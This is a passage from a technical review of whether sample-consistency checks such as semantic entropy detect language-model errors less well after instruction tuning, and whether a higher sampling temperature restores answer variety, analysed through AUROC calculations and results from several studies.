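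When Althoubi increased the number of samples from one to eight, the four reasoning models and the four non-reasoning models both achieved about a quarter of the possible accuracy gain on MATH-500. On the other four datasets, the reasoning models achieved 16% of the possible gain and the non-reasoning models 9%. When some but fewer than half of the samples were right, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models. The lower rate for reasoning models fits the idea that concentrated errors hurt voting, but the difference was not statistically significant.

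A consistency check doesn't get the same benefit, since having fewer wrong answers doesn't by itself raise the AUROC. Althoubi measured how well agreement among the eight samples separated right answers from wrong ones for Qwen3:

| Qwen3 size | Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8B | Other four sets | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| 32B | MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
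| 32B | Other four sets | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Agreement's AUROC was lower with reasoning on in all four cases, by 0.02 to 0.06. The drop is much smaller than the gap between inconsistent and self-consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' test, because here each AUROC covers all of the model's errors. The drop is also not very reliable. Agreement worked better with reasoning off on only three of the five individual question sets, and when Althoubi averaged over all eight models, it worked very slightly better for the reasoning models.

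## Whether consistency checks work worse on chat models than on base models

The argument that tuning weakens consistency checks has three premises:

1. Tuning makes a model's answers less varied.
2. Wrong answers lose more of their variety than right ones.
3. A consistency check can detect an error only if the sampled answers disagree.

If all three claims hold, a consistency check separates right answers from wrong ones less well on a chat model than on its base version. There is good evidence that tuning reduces variety, although the size of the loss depends on how researchers group the answers. The claim about disagreement follows from how the checks work. The conclusion depends most on the claim about wrong answers, which is also the hardest to find evidence on.

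### When a loss of variety does no harm

The simplest consistency check flags a question if any of the samples disagree. Let h be the share of wrong answers that it flags and f the share of right answers that it flags. Now pick one wrong and one right answer at random. The check ranks them correctly if it flags only the wrong one, which has probability h(1 − f). It ties if it flags both or neither, and a tie counts as half. Adding these gives

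AUROC = h(1 − f) + ½[hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)] = (1 + h − f)/2

Only the gap between h and f matters. The table shows two hypothetical base models and their chat versions, each with 40 wrong and 60 right answers.

| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | h − f | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 30 of 40 | 25 of 60 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Chat version of A | 16 of 40 | 4 of 60 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
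| Base model B | 30 of 40 | 10 of 60 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Chat version of B | 10 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Tuning cuts model A's flags from 55 to 20 without changing the AUROC, because h and f both fall by 35 percentage points. The chat version misses 24 wrong answers, compared with 10 for the base version, but raises far fewer false alarms.

For model B, tuning removes about the same proportion of flags from wrong answers (67%) as from right ones (70%), yet the AUROC drops by 0.19. In percentage points, h falls by 50 and f by only 12. A check that rarely flags right answers has few false alarms to remove, so it gets worse when tuning reduces variety about equally for right and wrong answers. A check that raises many false alarms on a base model, perhaps because the model drifts off the question, can improve after tuning.

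The number of samples matters too. Suppose a consistency check draws ten samples per question. A base model gives its most common answer 99% of the time on questions it gets right and 80% of the time on questions it gets wrong, and gives one other answer the rest of the time. Suppose also that tuning squares the odds of the most common answer on every question, as halving the temperature would for a choice between two tokens.

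| Odds of the favourite answer | Its share, right / wrong | Questions flagged, right / wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99% / 80% | 10% / 89% | 0.90 |
| Squared | 99.99% / 94% | 0.1% / 45% | 0.73 |
| Squared again | Almost 100% / 99.6% | Almost 0% / 4% | 0.52 |

Tuning treats right and wrong answers alike in this example, and at every step the model assigns lower probability to its wrong answers than to its right ones. But once both kinds of answer are nearly certain, ten samples are too few to reveal the difference. Strong enough sharpening will therefore make a check with a fixed number of samples fail, even if the sharpening doesn't target wrong answers. How much real tuning sharpens a model's answers has to be measured.

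### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same 22,267 PopQA and TriviaQA questions, using answers generated at temperature 0. They marked an answer as right if it contained one of the accepted names. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the confident errors (wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95) and confirmed that 98.6% were wrong.

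| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 97 | 1,366 | 14× |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 50 | 1,768 | 35× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 38 | 596 | 16× |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 56 | 560 | 10× |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 104 | 2,061 | 20× |

A fixed threshold is much less reliable with the chat models. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, about 3% to 4% were wrong with the base models and 11% to 26% with the chat models.

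But confident right answers also became much more common. Mistral-7B gave 2,378 of them before tuning and 4,133 after, and Qwen3-8B went from 1,885 to 5,140. To see how tuning changed the separation between right and wrong answers, we can treat the 0.95 threshold as a detector that flags every answer below it and apply the formula to the researchers' counts.

| Model | Wrong answers flagged, base / chat | Right answers flagged, base / chat | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat |
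|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.1% / 89.5% | 79.6% / 55.4% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% / 87.2% | 81.5% / 39.2% | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% / 95.1% | 88.6% / 50.8% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 99.4% / 95.2% | 86.8% / 55.0% | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.0% / 83.5% | 75.5% / 30.4% | 0.62 | 0.77 |

At this threshold, the detector works better on the chat version in all five pairs, because tuning pushed a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones past 0.95. This doesn't prove that chat models are easier to check. The base models rarely reach 0.95, so a lower threshold would probably raise their scores. The detector also uses token probabilities rather than agreement between samples. The calculation does show that a tenfold increase in confident errors doesn't necessarily mean worse separation.

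The same caution applies to calibration. Huang and colleagues found that the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.02 to 0.10 in the base models and 0.26 to 0.40 in the chat models. But a model that became overconfident by the same amount on every question would show such a gap and still rank its answers by confidence in the same order.

### Conflicting counts

Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 percentage points in every pair in the main results, but rises in an appendix that splits the results by question set. In the appendix, Mistral-7B goes from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Over all questions, that is a rise from 36% to 48%, whereas the main results show a fall from 52% to 42%. Huang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

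The counts of confident answers also conflict. The Mistral-7B base model has 2,378 confident right answers in the main results and 5,872 in the appendix. It has 97 confident errors in one place and 63 in another. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors increase 35-fold in the main results (50 to 1,768) but 10-fold in the appendix (92 to 924). Another passage lists 1,615 confident errors for the "unaligned base model", but a different part of the appendix lists that number for the instruction-tuned checkpoint.

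Confident errors rise at least tenfold in every version of the counts, so the direction of the change is clear. The appendix counts also give different results for the threshold detector. From base to chat model, its AUROC falls from 0.87 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B, rises from 0.88 to 0.91 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.88 to 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B, and stays at 0.91 for Qwen3-14B. Neither set of counts shows a clear loss of separation from tuning, but the sets differ so much that they only weakly support any precise claim.

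### The reported fall from 0.78 to 0.51

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy itself has an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51, barely better than chance, on instruction-tuned ones. This would be the strongest available evidence that tuning breaks consistency checks if it covered all of the models' answers, but they give both numbers in a single sentence, with no table, and don't name the models or the questions.

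The tabulated detection scores are all for chat models, and only for answers above the 0.95 threshold. On 500 confident errors and 500 confident correct answers from each model, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The 0.51 is so close to these scores that it is probably also for confident answers only.

A consistency check finds little variation in such answers, whichever model produced them. Take a three-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.95 and a single rival. At temperature 0.7, which Huang and colleagues used, each probability rises to 0.985, and all ten samples repeat the answer 64% of the time. They also describe sampling only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, which would leave these tokens with no rival. Right answers above the threshold repeat for the same reason. The selection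 of questions therefore pushes the AUROC toward 0.5, much as Tan and colleagues' selection of self-consistent errors did.

Confident errors make up only 5% to 16% of the chat models' wrong answers in the main results. The tabulated scores don't cover the other wrong answers, on which the samples would disagree more often. The base figure of 0.78 is also hard to interpret. The base models made only 38 to 104 confident errors each, so a score for those errors would be based on very few cases. If the 0.78 covers all of the base models' answers instead, it and the 0.51 were measured on different kinds of question.

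Huang and colleagues call 68.4% of confident errors "rigid", meaning that repeated sampling reproduces the same wrong answer. Their entropy figures fit if 68.4% is the average share of samples that repeated the error, or about seven in ten. In that case, many confident errors still had some samples that gave a different answer. The figures don't fit if 68.4% is the share of errors that recurred in all ten samples. For Mistral-7B, the ten samples had an average entropy of 0.78, so if 68.4% of the errors had an entropy of 0, the others would have to average 2.47, which is above the maximum of ln 10 = 2.30 for ten samples.

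The detection results also contradict each other. The reported AUROCs are 0.535 and 0.516, but when the check is set to catch 95% of errors, it reportedly flags only 8.2% of correct answers for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen3-8B. Those rates would require an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.918 = 0.87 on Mistral-7B and 0.95 on Qwen3-8B.

A separate experiment suggests that the low AUROCs are the correct figures. In it, chat models declined to answer when fewer than three of five samples agreed. This removed 6.3% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 1.0% of its confident right answers. For Qwen3-8B, it removed 1.5% of the confident errors and none of the confident right answers. By the formula, those rates correspond to AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.51. So agreement does seem almost useless on a chat model's most confident answers, but this doesn't show that it works worse on the chat model's answers as a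 whole.

### How much of the effect comes from the chat template

Yun and colleagues had found that chat models give more varied output without their chat template, so part of the difference between base and chat models might come from the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this by counting confident errors in three conditions: the base model with two example questions and answers, the chat model with its template, and the chat model with a bare prompt.

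| Model | Base model | Chat model with template | Chat model, bare prompt | Share of the increase left without the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Even with the bare prompt, the chat models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions, so the template can't be the whole cause. But removing the template eliminated most of the increase for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and about half of it for Mistral-7B. These counts don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the effect.

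The test doesn't isolate the template either. The researchers describe the base and bare prompts as identical, but the prompts printed in their appendix differ. The base prompt contains two worked examples and an instruction to reply with only the entity's name, while the bare prompt contains only the question and "A:". Without the instruction, a chat model may write a full sentence, and some errors would then fall below 0.95, as Zephyr's did after SFT, even though the model favored the wrong name just as strongly. The bare prompt may therefore understate the effect of the weights. A fair test would use the same instruction and examples throughout and change only the template markers.

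The experiment also counted confident errors, not detection scores, so we know that the template changes how sure chat models look but not whether removing it would make a consistency check more accurate.

### Llama 2 before and after RLHF

The main evidence that consistency checks still work after tuning comes from *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), which compared Meta's Llama 2 base models with the versions Meta tuned with RLHF. The researchers computed semantic entropy over several samples, using a small entailment model to group the answers as Kuhn and colleagues did. They also scored each answer by its negative log-likelihood, which needs only one sample and is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability.

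Of the five question sets, TriviaQA and SciQA (which covers scientific publications) test knowledge without supporting text, while CoQA includes a passage. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Questions | Semantic entropy, base | Semantic entropy, RLHF | Negative log-likelihood, base | Negative log-likelihood, RLHF |
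|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| SciQA | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| CoQA | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| StrategyQA | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Tomani and colleagues found that the RLHF version of the 70-billion-parameter model gave answers with fewer different meanings and was more confident in them. The average AUROC of semantic entropy stayed the same, which is direct evidence that tuning can reduce variety without weakening detection.

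The average combines large changes in both directions. Semantic entropy's score fell by 0.11 on CoQA and rose by 0.11 on StrategyQA. It fell most where the base model's score was highest, as one would expect if tuning does little to improve a check that already has few false alarms. However, five question sets are too few to establish that pattern, and chance alone tends to produce it, because an unusually high score is likely to be followed by a lower one. On GSM8K, the check was worse than guessing for both models.

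The negative log-likelihood improved on all five sets, by 0.12 on average. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' counts at the 0.95 threshold. One likely reason is that a base model's answers vary more in length and form, so their total probability depends more on their wording than on whether they are correct.

### What Tomani and colleagues' score measures

Tomani and colleagues define semantic entropy as the unweighted average of −ln p(c) over the groups, whereas the standard formula weights each group by its probability.

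The reported difference is large. In a test on a different question set, the RLHF model's wrong answers had an average semantic entropy of 6.96. Standard semantic entropy can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of samples, so a score of 6.96 would take more than 1,000 samples. The score must therefore include how probable the answers are as well as how much they disagree.

For example, if every sampled answer is Sydney, the standard score is 0 regardless of the probability the model gives that answer. Tomani and colleagues' formula instead gives −ln p(c), which is 0.51 if the Sydney group has a probability of 0.6 and 0.01 if it has a probability of 0.99. Their score can therefore still rank two questions when all the samples for each question agree.

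Part of the stability in Tomani and colleagues' results may therefore come from the token probabilities, which became more informative after tuning, rather than from disagreement between samples. A user who sees only a chat model's text can't use those probabilities and has to count answers instead. Tomani and colleagues didn't test a version that counts answers, so we don't know how much its performance would have dropped after tuning.

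The labels also add some noise. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. In a check of 200 answers from each dataset, accuracy on TriviaQA was 85.0% by this rule and 87.5% by human judgment, and accuracy on SciQA was 65.0% by the rule and 77.0% by human judgment. At least 12% of the checked SciQA answers were therefore wrongly marked incorrect. If the model gave those answers consistently, they would look like self-consistent errors and lower the AUROC. Base and chat models phrase their answers differently, so the rule may mislabel one type's answers more often than the other's.

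### Tuning that makes the good answers uniform

In another experiment by Tomani and colleagues, tuning made semantic entropy much more useful for separating unsafe responses from safe ones. They gave prompts designed to provoke harmful answers to three 7-billion-parameter models: the Llama 2 base model, Vicuna (Llama 2 with instruction tuning only) and Meta's RLHF version.

| Prompts | Base | Instruction tuning only | RLHF |
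|---|---|---|---|
| AttaQ | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| AutoDAN | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The RLHF model responded safely about 92% of the time on both sets of prompts. Its scores were plausibly high because tuning taught it to refuse in a few standard ways, which made its safe responses uniform while its occasional unsafe responses remained varied. That would be the opposite of what the argument for weaker checks assumes.

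This result depends on how responses are judged safe. The scores above use a list of keywords. With the Llama Guard classifier instead, the RLHF model's AUROC on AttaQ fell from 0.77 to 0.52. Factual questions also have no equivalent of the standard refusal, unless a developer trains the model to say it doesn't know.

### Scores for chat models on all of their answers

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 12 models, which were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral-7B. They drew ten samples at temperature 1 and had another language model grade a separate answer. Their scores cover all of a model's answers, not only the confident ones. For the two largest chat models, these were the AUROCs of semantic entropy and of the method that the researchers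 propose, kernel language entropy:

| Questions | Llama-2-70B Chat, semantic entropy | Llama-2-70B Chat, kernel method | Falcon-40B Instruct, semantic entropy | Falcon-40B Instruct, kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| SVAMP (math problems) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
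| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Semantic entropy scores between 0.62 and 0.85, well above the 0.51 that Huang and colleagues report for instruction-tuned models. Farquhar and colleagues' average on an overlapping set of chat models, 0.790, is also well above 0.51. Consistency checks can therefore work reasonably well on chat models, at least those from 2023, but these results don't show whether they worked better on the base versions.

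The kernel method measures how similar two answers are instead of deciding whether they belong in the same group. An entailment model scores each pair of answers in both directions, giving 1 point for each direction in which one answer implies the other, 0.5 if the relation is neutral and 0 if it is a contradiction. Standard semantic entropy put the BSkyB answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, but the kernel method would give them 1.5 out of 2, because the full date implies the year and the reverse direction is neutral.

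The method turns these scores into a matrix and computes an entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues. With two equally weighted answers, the entropy is 0.69 if they are unrelated, 0.56 if their similarity is 0.5 and 0 if they are identical. On Llama-2-70B Chat, the method raised the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79, so crude grouping causes part of the apparent failure of consistency checks on chat models. The method can't help when every sample gives exactly the same answer, because the entropy is still 0.

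Nikitin and colleagues report that methods using token probabilities did better on models without instruction tuning, and they recommend including those probabilities only for such models. This seems to conflict with Tomani and colleagues' finding that the probability of a single answer became more informative after RLHF, but the two studies made different comparisons. Nikitin and colleagues ranked methods against each other, while Tomani and colleagues tracked one method before and after tuning.

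Comparing scores across studies can't settle whether consistency checks work worse on chat models. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama-2-70B Chat in Nikitin and colleagues' test and 0.85 for an RLHF version of Llama 2 in Tomani and colleagues'. That difference of 0.08 is about as large as the 0.07 gap between base and RLHF models within Tomani and colleagues' results. Nikitin and colleagues also report a standard error of about 0.03 for most of their scores. If Tomani and colleagues' scores are equally uncertain, a gap of 0.07 could easily be chance, but a gap of 0.11 probably isn't.

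### Accuracy changes which errors the check has to find

A model's accuracy usually changes during tuning, so the base and chat versions get different questions wrong. That difference alone can lower the check's AUROC, even if the check still catches every error it caught before.

In the earlier example, the check flagged 30 of imaginary base model B's 40 wrong answers and 10 of its 60 right ones. Suppose tuning teaches the model the answers to 15 of the questions with flagged wrong answers, so that it now gets them right in every sample, and changes nothing else. The chat version has 25 wrong answers, 15 of them flagged, and 75 right ones, 10 of them flagged. The AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.73, but a user who trusts the unflagged answers is better off, because the same 10 unflagged errors now make up 13% of those answers instead of 17%.

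Comparing the two versions only on questions that both get right or both get wrong would remove this effect. In the example, the check does equally well on those questions before and after tuning. Althoubi made a similar adjustment when testing the effect of reasoning. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Tomani and colleagues report such a comparison for base and chat models. Huang and colleagues' accuracy figures also contradict each other, so we can't tell whether the effect would favor the base or the chat models in their results.

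Tomani and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the share of questions the model declines to answer, which is closer to what a user cares about. The area under that curve was 0.94 for both the base and RLHF models on TriviaQA. On SciQA it was 0.77 for the base model and 0.83 for the RLHF model. This measure depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well the check detects wrong answers, so the gain on SciQA doesn't show that the check improved.

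### Explanations for the conflicting results

The choice of questions explains much of the apparent conflict. Huang and colleagues' near-chance scores apply to answers that the model was very sure of, while the higher scores in the other studies apply to all answers. The type of question also matters. Tomani and colleagues compared one pair of model versions, and between the two, semantic entropy got better on some question sets and worse on others. Researchers also use different formulas for semantic entropy, but nobody has measured how much this changed the comparison.

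The tuning recipe and the age of the models are more speculative explanations. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers may tune newer models more heavily. Huang and colleagues' results for Tulu-3 fit this idea, because confident errors increased with each additional training stage. But more tuning doesn't always weaken the check. When Yu and colleagues trained three chat models further with a reward for correct answers alone, the average AUROC of semantic entropy moved by no more than 0.02.

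Qwen3-14B is the best candidate for a newer model on which consistency checks fail. It lost far more answer groups than any other model in Liu's main comparison, and it made the most confident errors of the five chat models in Huang and colleagues' main results. But the 0.95 threshold separated right answers from wrong ones better on Qwen3-14B than on the other four, so its probabilities still carried information about its errors after tuning. It is unclear whether ten samples would reveal that information, and Huang and colleagues give no semantic entropy score for its answers as a whole.

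## Raising the temperature and other ways to draw more varied samples

Most people who run consistency checks can't retrain the model, but they can often change how they sample from it. The obvious change is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely answers more likely. The added variety improves a check only if wrong answers vary more than right ones.

### When a higher temperature undoes tuning

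Suppose tuning raised the probability of every answer to the fourth power and rescaled the results to add up to 1. The reference model's 50% Sydney, 30% Canberra and 20% Melbourne would become 87%, 11% and 2%. Ten samples would then all agree 24% of the time, up from 0.1%. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so if every answer is a single token, T = 4 restores the original probabilities.

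A higher temperature can make a consistency check useful again in the same way. In the earlier example, where tuning squared the odds of the favorite answer twice, the AUROC of a ten-sample check fell from 0.90 to 0.52. The table shows results for the same tuned model at higher temperatures. Each question has only two possible answers, and the simple check flags any disagreement.

| Temperature | Share of the favorite answer, right / wrong | Questions flagged, right / wrong | AUROC, simple check | AUROC, semantic entropy |
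|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% / 99.6% | Almost 0% / 4% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 99.99% / 94% | 0.1% / 45% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 99% / 80% | 10% / 89% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 91% / 67% | 62% / 98% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 76% / 59% | 94% / 99.5% | 0.53 | 0.76 |

At a temperature of 4, the preference-tuned model behaves like its base version again. At higher temperatures, its correct answers also vary, and the simple consistency check flags most of them. Semantic entropy works up to a higher temperature because it also reflects how many samples disagree. Finding the best temperature requires a set of questions with known answers.

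### Why one temperature doesn't suit every question

Raising all probabilities to the same power applies the same adjustment to every question, whereas the effect of preference tuning varies. Under the KL penalty, the odds grow with the reward gap, which differs between questions. With β = 0.2, the raters' 70% preference for Sydney on the Australia question multiplies Sydney's odds by 69. On the question from the entropy-bonus example, which the reference model gets right 98% of the time, the raters have no preference among the answers, so tuning changes nothing.

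| Model | Australia question: Sydney / Canberra / Melbourne | Semantic entropy | Known question: right / wrong / wrong | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% / 30% / 20% | 1.03 | 98% / 1% / 1% | 0.11 |
| Tuned, T = 1 | 98.6% / 0.9% / 0.6% | 0.08 | 98% / 1% / 1% | 0.11 |
| Tuned, T = 7 | 50% / 26% / 24% | 1.04 | 49% / 25% / 25% | 1.05 |

The reference model's entropy is correctly higher for the question it answers with Sydney than for the question it knows. After tuning, the entropy for the Sydney question is slightly lower than for the other. Sampling at T = 7 returns Sydney's probability to about 50%, but it also makes the model give more varied answers to the question it knows. In this example, the order stays wrong at every temperature because tuning gave Sydney a larger lead over competing answers than the known answer has.

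Longer answers add a separate problem because temperature acts on each token, not on the whole answer. Suppose the model either writes "Sydney" straight away or starts with "It's" and then chooses between "Canberra" and "Melbourne". Even if tuning had raised the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power, sampling each token at T = 4 would give 61% Sydney, 23% Canberra and 15% Melbourne instead of the original split.

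Raising the temperature also produces more nonsense, which is a more serious problem. Suppose that at every step the best token has a probability of 99.9%, and 1,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. A ten-token answer is free of nonsense 99% of the time at a temperature of 1, 39% of the time at 1.5 and 0.1% of the time at 2. Excluding unlikely tokens reduces the nonsense, but it may also exclude the rare alternative answers that the consistency check needs.

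### The repair at a temperature of 2.5

The main evidence that a single temperature can undo the effect of tuning comes from a quick experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). A model tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless had badly calibrated probabilities, but setting T = 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

Because one value worked for all three, tuning seems to have sharpened this model's probabilities fairly evenly. Kadavath and colleagues also point to an earlier finding on gender bias that RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. Their usual multiple-choice format labels each option with a letter, so an answer is a single token, the case in which temperature works best. But calibration is averaged over many questions, so a good result can hide questions on which tuning sharpened the probabilities much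 more. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't repair.

The method is limited because RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, as Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) later found in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. They trained a small add-on that predicts a separate temperature for every token, and report that it improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. A user who can only set one temperature for the whole answer can't do this.

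*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested whether a high temperature would make models hedge more. Even at the maximum setting, the models were more likely to use phrases that express confidence than phrases that express doubt. This is unsurprising, because temperature never changes which token is the most likely. One public reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, gave answers with expressions of doubt an average score of −1.86, against 0.82 for answers with expressions of confidence and 4.03 for plain ones. Raising the temperature therefore doesn't restore the expressions of doubt that preference tuning may have removed.

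*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far Qwen3 models' outputs were from target distributions. This is the average distance probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Qwen3 size | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | After further training, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.313 | 0.416 | – | 0.209 |
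| 1.7B | 0.356 | 0.338 | 0.341 | 0.166 |
| 4B | 0.332 | 0.324 | 0.252 | 0.163 |
| 8B | 0.322 | 0.262 | 0.252 | 0.120 |
| 14B | 0.246 | 0.229 | 0.209 | 0.116 |

For the four larger models, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the distance from the target distribution by 4% to 24%, while further training reduced it by 51% to 63%. For the smallest model, a higher temperature increased the distance. The experiments measured how closely the models reproduce that distribution, so they don't show how well the models' samples reveal errors.

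### How much variety a higher temperature adds

Liu drew five samples per question on 50 questions from TruthfulQA. The single-cluster rate fell from 62% at T = 0.3 to 38% at T = 1.5. Because Liu groups answers by letter overlap, some of the drop may come from more varied wording. The rates also aren't comparable with the 28.5% that Liu found for Qwen3-14B on 200 questions with ten samples each, because fewer samples make full agreement more likely.

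Liu then tried other sampling settings in that larger test of Qwen3-14B's chat version. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

| Setting | Single-cluster rate | Average groups in ten samples | Average semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 28.5% | 3.58 | 0.832 |
| T = 1, nucleus with p = 0.95 | 30.0% | 3.55 | 0.827 |
| T = 1, nucleus with p = 0.9 | 33.5% | 3.40 | 0.786 |
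| T = 0.7 | 30.0% | 2.96 | 0.668 |

None of the three alternatives beat plain sampling at T = 1, and Liu concludes that changing the sampling method can't undo the loss of diversity. But nucleus sampling removes unlikely tokens and T = 0.7 makes them rarer, so all three alternatives should reduce variety. Liu would have needed to include temperatures above 1 in this larger experiment to test the conclusion.

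*HACK* (2025) found that Mistral models made more errors with high certainty, as measured by semantic entropy, at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, although they made such errors at both.

### Whether a higher temperature improves detection

*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) measured detection at three temperatures on a chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using TriviaQA questions. The AUROCs before the paper's own further training were:

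| Detector | T = 0.6 | T = 0.8 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.874 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.821 |

SelfCheckGPT improved steadily, by 0.03 in total, while semantic entropy barely moved. Changing the model itself mattered more. After further training with three methods that adjust only a small part of a model, semantic entropy scored between 0.851 and 0.882 across the same temperatures. These results come from one small model and one set of trivia questions, where the check already worked well, so a higher temperature had little room to improve it.

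*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models, on which the check had much more room to improve. It used seven sets of questions and tasks, including financial summaries and reading handwritten bank checks. With samples drawn at T = 1, standard semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.51 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.55 for GPT-5.4. Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of wrong answers. Across temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, higher settings generally reduced the number of questions with only one group but didn't consistently raise the AUROC.

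This is the most direct evidence that extra variety doesn't automatically help, but it has weaknesses. The datasets contain only 30 to 200 examples each, so modest gains would be hard to see. The researchers also grouped answers by embedding similarity, using a cutoff they set for each dataset but didn't adjust for each model. A cutoff that merges different answers would hide disagreement at any temperature.

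Too high a temperature can also reduce detection. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned the temperature for their check on 500 TriviaQA questions with Llama-3-8B. The check worked best at T = 0.8 and worse at extreme values, which they attribute to redundant or low-quality answers. *Decoding Memories* (2025) also uses 0.8, but as a compromise with speed, because its method saves computation by reusing text that samples share, and samples share more text at lower temperatures.

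### Temperature and the most confident errors

A higher temperature might help most with errors the model makes with high confidence. Huang and colleagues varied the temperature for 1,000 of the confident errors in their study, drawing ten samples per question from the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Temperature | Samples repeating the error | Samples with the right answer | AUROC of agreement |
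|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 0.528 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 0.535 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 0.548 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2 | 96.1% | 0.8% | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 86.8% | 2.6% | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 72.3% | 5.9% | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 49.5% | 10.8% | 0.525 |

The samples became much more varied, with fewer than half repeating the error at T = 1. But the AUROC rose by less than 0.04 for Mistral-7B and 0.02 for Qwen3-8B. If these figures are right, the models' confident correct answers must have varied nearly as much as the wrong ones.

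Huang and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased the share of Mistral-7B's samples with the right answer from 7% to 12%, which is still far too low for a majority vote to select it. They nevertheless write that accuracy does not improve at T = 1, and that the output becomes incoherent.

The repetition rates are also surprisingly low. If every token has an average probability of 0.95, a three-token answer should recur in at least 86% of samples at T = 1. A rate of 44% is possible only if the answers averaged 16 tokens or more, so the table can't be correct if the model mostly replied with short names.

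None of Pawar and colleagues, Huang and colleagues or *Small Updates, Big Doubts* measured detection above T = 1.2, less than half the temperature that repaired calibration in 2022. A newer, heavily tuned model might need a higher temperature, at least for short answers, but the worked examples above show why raising it could improve or worsen detection.

### Rephrasing the question

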